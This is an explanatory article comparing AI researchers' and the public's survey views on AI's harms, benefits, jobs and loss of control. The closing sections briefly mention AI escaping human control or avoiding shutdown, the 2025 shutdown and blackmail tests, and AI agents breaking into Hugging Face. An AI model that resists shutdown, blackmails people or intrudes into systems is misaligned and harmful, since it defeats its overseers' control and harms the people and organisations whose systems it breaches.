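The widest gaps in Pew's results are over AI's benefits, and the UK comparison also shows a wide gap there. Fewer than 1% of the researchers in the UCL survey thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, but 36% of the British public did. In the same surveys, 9% of researchers and 28% of the public thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

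An older American comparison separates risks from benefits more clearly. For the dissertation *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, Bao (2022) surveyed 2,352 US-based scientists who had published on AI and compared their answers with those of 2,700 US adults from an earlier survey. Both groups rated how likely AI was to have each of five harmful and five beneficial effects, on a scale from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (certain).

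| How likely is AI to … | Scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| **Harms** | | |
| worsen inequality in society | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| give some people too much power | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| threaten personal liberties | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| change what it means to be human | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| replace workers | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| **Benefits** | | |
| strengthen the US economy | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| increase national security | 4.6 | 4.0 |
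| improve people's health | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| reduce bias in human decisions | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| help fight terrorism | 4.8 | 4.1 |

Scientists and the public gave the five harms the same average rating, 4.6. Scientists rated the five benefits higher than the public did, with an average of 4.8 compared with 3.9.

Job loss also fits this pattern, although it sharply divided the two groups in Pew's survey. Bao's respondents judged how likely AI was to replace workers, and both groups thought it fairly likely. Pew instead asked respondents how concerned they were. An expert may expect AI to replace many workers but feel little concern because they also expect the economy to grow and other work to appear.

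Average ratings don't show how many people see both great danger and great promise in AI. Bao used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of answers, and found that 41% of the scientists and 29% of the public rated both harms and benefits as likely. Another 21% of scientists and 33% of the public expected harms but few benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues cite somewhat different figures from the version of this study that Bao, Calice and Brossard published in 2025. In that version, 41% of scientists and 21% of the public expected both harms and benefits, while 10% of scientists and 25% of the public expected harms but few benefits. The shares evidently depend on where the analysis draws the boundaries between groups. In both versions, the largest group of scientists sees AI as both dangerous and useful, so enthusiasm about AI is poor evidence that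 a scientist isn't worried.

Experts may expect more benefits from AI because they know more about what it can do, or because they have more to gain. In Pew's survey, 76% of experts but only 24% of the public thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them personally. Experts whose careers depend on AI have reasons to think well of it, but they may also have chosen those careers because they already did.

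Gender accounts for only a little of the gap in optimism between AI experts and the public. Most AI experts are men, and men in both groups were more optimistic than women. Among experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 22% of men and 12% of women among the public. Female experts were therefore more optimistic than men in the general public.

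Bao cites a survey by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, of 524 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The researchers also differed from the American public in which institutions they trusted, with more trust in scientific associations and international institutions and less in the military. A researcher and a member of the public could therefore agree on how dangerous an AI system is but disagree about who should be in charge of it.

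### AI that thinks for itself

These comparisons provide little direct evidence of views on loss of control. Bao's list of harms does not include it. The closest question in Pew's survey was whether AI would cause "major harm to humans", which could mean widespread fraud or a system that nobody can stop. The public was more pessimistic on this question. Only 18% of the public thought such harm unlikely, compared with 46% of experts, and 35% of the public thought it extremely or very likely.

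Pew also asked whether AI would be able to think on its own within 20 years. Of the public, 40% thought this extremely or very likely, while 48% of experts thought it unlikely. People who expect machines to think for themselves have more reason to expect them to disobey. This could partly explain why Brauner and colleagues found that the German public leaned towards expecting AI to escape human control, while experts leaned against it. But AI would not have to think in any human sense to avoid being switched off, so some experts may have objected to the question's wording and still taken the danger seriously.

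In Pew's survey, 20% of experts said major harm from AI was very likely, far more than the share in UCL's survey who named existential risk as their greatest worry. The shares differ both because Pew's question was vaguer and because Pew did not make experts choose a single worry.

### Answers from before 2025

Publication dates make this evidence look newer than it is. O'Donovan and colleagues published their paper in March 2026, but the researchers answered the survey in June and July 2024. Pew's experts answered between August and October 2024. Field's survey must date from before late January 2025, when the paper was finished. Bao surveyed scientists in March and April 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and compared their answers with those from a public survey in February and March 2020.

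All these experts answered before the widely reported shutdown and blackmail tests of 2025, and before AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Americans have become more pessimistic about jobs since 2024. Comparing newer polls of the public with the 39% of experts who said in 2024 that they expected fewer jobs would suggest a wider gap, but experts may have become more pessimistic too.

Researchers' views on loss of control may also have shifted. The UCL respondent who was unworried about "gone-rogue AI" answered two years before the break-in at Hugging Face, and nobody has published a more recent answer from that person.
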